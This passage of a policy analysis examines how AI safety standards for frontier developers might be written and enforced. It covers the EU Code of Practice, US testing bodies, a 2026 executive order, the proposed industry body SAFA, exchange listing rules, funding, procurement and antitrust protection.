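The Code was also easier to write, because much of it describes how a company should organise itself. Commitment 8, for example, requires developers to decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who monitors them and who checks the rest. Even this needed explaining, and in October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret the commitment, with a detailed checklist. The Code also leaves developers to set their own criteria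 for acceptable risk. If the 13 experts had needed to agree on a pass mark for a test of biological weapons risk, they would probably have taken much longer than nine months.

### American bodies that test and advise

CAISI is the nearest American equivalent to the Commission's AI Office, but it can't order a standard or impose one. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in June 2025. It has published draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models and tests models under voluntary agreements, the first of which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. By July 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI had agreed in principle to testing before release, which left Meta as the last major holdout, according to The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026).

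In return, developers may benefit from what government testers know about weapons or foreign hackers, and officials may be less likely to object to a release if the developer has cooperated. The Next Web reports that the administration had asked OpenAI to slow a release while reviews caught up.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. A few days earlier, leading developers had promised the Biden White House that they would create or join a forum for shared safety standards. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in 2024. It has published reports on testing and on safety frameworks, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities.

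The Frontier Model Forum has not produced a standard that binds its members. The White House got the organisation it asked for within days, but it had not asked for a specific document by a set date. Joining required little of a company and helped its reputation, and members remained free to ignore whatever the Forum published.

### The executive order and the offer to the G7

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier plan had allowed up to 90 days. The order gave several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and NIST, 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The head of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be covered, so developers can't exclude their own models through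 their choice of definition, as they might under Google's plan.

According to Mondaq (2026), the government promises in the order to protect participants' trade secrets and model weights, although it left the details for later. Participants can also help choose the "trusted partners" that get early access to a new model. A company may decline without penalty, but Mondaq suggests that the risk of harming its reputation and drawing attention from national security officials could make participation nearly compulsory in practice. That seems right, since the administration made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models the same month.

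The result is useful to government but isn't a safety standard in the ordinary sense. A benchmark that identifies dangerous models doesn't specify the safeguards those models need. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't judge how demanding it is, and companies that didn't take part can't simply adopt it.

Two weeks later, on 17 June, the heads of several AI companies met the G7 leaders at Evian in France. Hassabis proposed a standards body led by the United States that would work closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". The companies had a clear commercial reason to propose common rules, since following one set costs less than following seven. They brought no draft standard, and nobody was required to produce one afterwards.

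Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that governments should accept the idea, provided that government and civil society help write the standards and countries enforce them. It points to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write rules against money laundering. Countries that ignore those rules risk being blacklisted, which makes it harder for their banks to do business abroad.

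The example is a good one, but it works by putting pressure on governments. A similar scheme for AI would need countries to agree on what to do about a government that let its developers ignore the standard, and the United States, where most of the leading developers are, would be the hardest to blacklist. The piece also cites the Basel Committee on bank supervision as a G7 creation after the 2008 crisis, but central bankers founded it in 1974. After the crisis, the committee issued a stricter set of rules, Basel III. This suggests that an existing international body may help governments act quickly once a crisis makes them willing.

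### The White House accord and the companies' own body

In an accord of 29 September, six companies promised to meet and agree on standards. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* gives the accord's formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Meta and Nvidia signed it weeks after their chief executives had helped to stop a stronger plan, for a body under government supervision.

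The White House had drafted an executive order to create that body, but stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Their behaviour fits the participation condition. A company gives up little by signing an accord without penalties, and signing may make a binding rule less likely.

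Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then started working on a standards body by themselves, which OpenAI confirmed on 15 September (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

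SAFA would have a more practical job than the Frontier Model Forum. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists its planned tasks:

- support outside organisations that test models before release
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- define what developers' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice
- set qualifications for independent auditors

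The third could be the most valuable. If two companies both promise to test for "dangerous capabilities" but run different tests, an outsider can't tell which promise is worth more. A common definition would let auditors, customers and perhaps courts compare the promises, though it could be based on the weaker test.

The companies had first wanted government involvement, but the White House told them to reach consensus within the industry before it would take part. Like the "broad consensus" rule in copyright law, that condition let the companies that least wanted a standard delay the others. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products.

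Because the three companies are continuing without Meta, it can't veto their standards, but they can't bind it to them either. 李 reports that the first round of assessments isn't expected to include Meta or many developers of open models, although SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the founders will write rules that shut these developers out. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body mainly to answer public concern.

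SAFA is nonetheless evidence that some competitors will try to write standards without a safe harbour. Its founders have other reasons to do so, such as a summer of alarming incidents and the hope of shaping whatever law Congress passes. As of early December 2026, SAFA had a name, a list of tasks and possible leaders, but it had not published a standard.

### A stock exchange rule

Another route is through stock exchange rules. On 1 December 2026 the Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, asked the SEC to approve rules on AI safety. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) reports that the rules would require an annual independent examination and public reports on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards.

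An exchange can make a rule compulsory for every company that lists there, and the SEC must then decide on the rule by a legal deadline. If the SEC does nothing, the rule takes effect. This default is a sensible way to get a decision, but it is not evidence of whether companies will sign up.

Long-Term Stock Exchange rules on AI may not lead to standards for frontier AI, because an AI company can avoid them by listing on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq. The exchange's *Listing Standards* describes existing principles that let each company build policies that reflect "who you are". If the AI rules work in the same way, an examiner would mostly check a company against its own promises. The companies most likely to accept that are those that want to show investors how careful they are.

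Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, so investors have begun to ask about such checks. *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), a commentary in The Korea Times, proposes a law modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers to assess their own financial controls and many companies to pay an auditor to verify the result. A statute would apply on every exchange, so a company could avoid it only by staying private.

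Accounting is a harsh precedent for companies. After the Enron scandal, Congress also took the power to write auditing standards for listed companies away from the accountants' professional body and gave it to a new board under the SEC. Accountants had been able to write stricter standards themselves for decades, but they lost that role when investors stopped trusting the result.

### Deadlines and default rules

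Setting deadlines is one of several ways governments can push a standards body to finish a text, and the evidence on it is mixed. NERC delivered a standard on physical security within 90 days of FERC's order, while CEN and CENELEC missed two consecutive deadlines. Some of the difference is because NERC had one narrow subject to cover and the European bodies had ten. NERC also had a legal duty to obey and a regulator that could penalise it. CEN and CENELEC had accepted a request, and when they were late, the main result was that everybody got more time.

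A deadline therefore needs an unwelcome rule that applies if nobody meets it. The Code of Practice is the best AI example, because developers' duties would have begun even without the Code. The high-risk standards had a similar rule on paper until legislators gave it up.

They gave it up because enforcing it would have looked unreasonable. Thousands of businesses, many of them small, would have faced duties that nobody had explained in detail. Frontier developers would probably get less sympathy, because they are few and rich and know more than anyone else about how to test their models. Legislators could also choose a default that officials can apply without further preparation, such as a duty to let CAISI test a model before release, as long as CAISI has the staff.

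Another default is ordinary liability, if the legislature withholds a safe harbour until an official approves a standard. Nobody has to impose this default, so politicians have no deadline to postpone, but developers must fear lawsuits enough to want the protection. California's SB 813 uses neither default, so a developer loses nothing if the agency's working groups fail to agree on a standard.

### Money

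The EU has paid for participation in standards work, so its experience shows what funding can achieve. The Commission gives an average of €1.37 million a year to a consumer group, €833,000 to an environmental group and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation for their work on all kinds of standards. Small Business Standards received €1.65 million. A separate programme has paid more than €7 million to over 900 European experts, an average of just under €8,000 each.

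These grants seem to have broadened participation in JTC 21. The consumer group has experts in all of the committee's working groups, and the trade unions lead its work on inclusiveness. These organisations still complain about how long the work takes and what it costs them. The Commission also gave CEN and CENELEC grants specifically for the AI standards, but the standards were still late, and there is no sign that the funding sped up the work.

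America mainly lacks testers. Some of the people planning SAFA think CAISI doesn't have the resources to examine frontier models thoroughly. Private money is already filling the gap. Anthropic has promised at least $1 billion over five years to expand independent assessment of AI, and the consulting firm Accenture will add another $1 billion. The total is about $400 million a year, nearly 27 times CAISI's current $15 million budget. Whoever runs most of the tests will probably know most about how to write a standard for them, so a government that wants a say in the standard may have to pay for its own testers.

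Companies tend to like this kind of public funding. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told Congress that he would prefer funding for testing infrastructure to a formal approval regime. Public funding can make a good standard possible, but it doesn't oblige developers to accept one.

### Procurement

A government can also refuse to buy from companies that don't follow a standard, as Thomas suggests for AI. The closest test is the Defense Department's experience with cybersecurity. From the end of 2017, it required contractors handling certain sensitive information to follow a NIST security standard, but let them vouch for their own compliance. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors were not following the standard consistently. The department did not begin to phase in a stricter programme, with outside assessments for some contracts, until November 2025.

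A purchasing rule could therefore get suppliers to adopt a standard on paper quickly, but the buyer had to check that they followed it before relying on it. McDonald's and its competitors audited their suppliers' slaughterhouses, and practice there improved sharply.

Both cases are about following a standard that somebody else had written. Procurement might draw developers into writing one if the government announced that it would buy only from companies that met a standard by a certain date, and then let developers help draft it. The government's leverage would be limited, because leading developers also sell to businesses and consumers worldwide, and a company that cared little about government work could ignore the rule.

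### Antitrust protection

The lack of antitrust protection hasn't stopped companies from founding the Frontier Model Forum or planning SAFA. This is some evidence that fear of antitrust law isn't what keeps developers from agreeing on tests or incident reports. We can infer much less from it about agreements to slow down. Amodei wrote in September that the industry should improve models more slowly, and a joint promise to do that is the kind of agreement Felstead thinks courts might condemn.

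The Defense Production Act offers a partial precedent. In August 2020, about five months after the COVID-19 national emergency began, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act to set up an agreement that let competing companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment and gave them a defence against antitrust claims. Those companies were trying to increase supply, however. An agreement to release fewer AI models, or to release them later, would be harder to defend to the public and perhaps to a court.

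The government could grant such protection on conditions, for instance that SAFA let smaller and open-model developers take part, publish its standards, and have officials attend its meetings. This would partly address the fear that the founders will write rules for their own benefit. The protection would be useful to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but would offer little to Meta, which doesn't want to coordinate.
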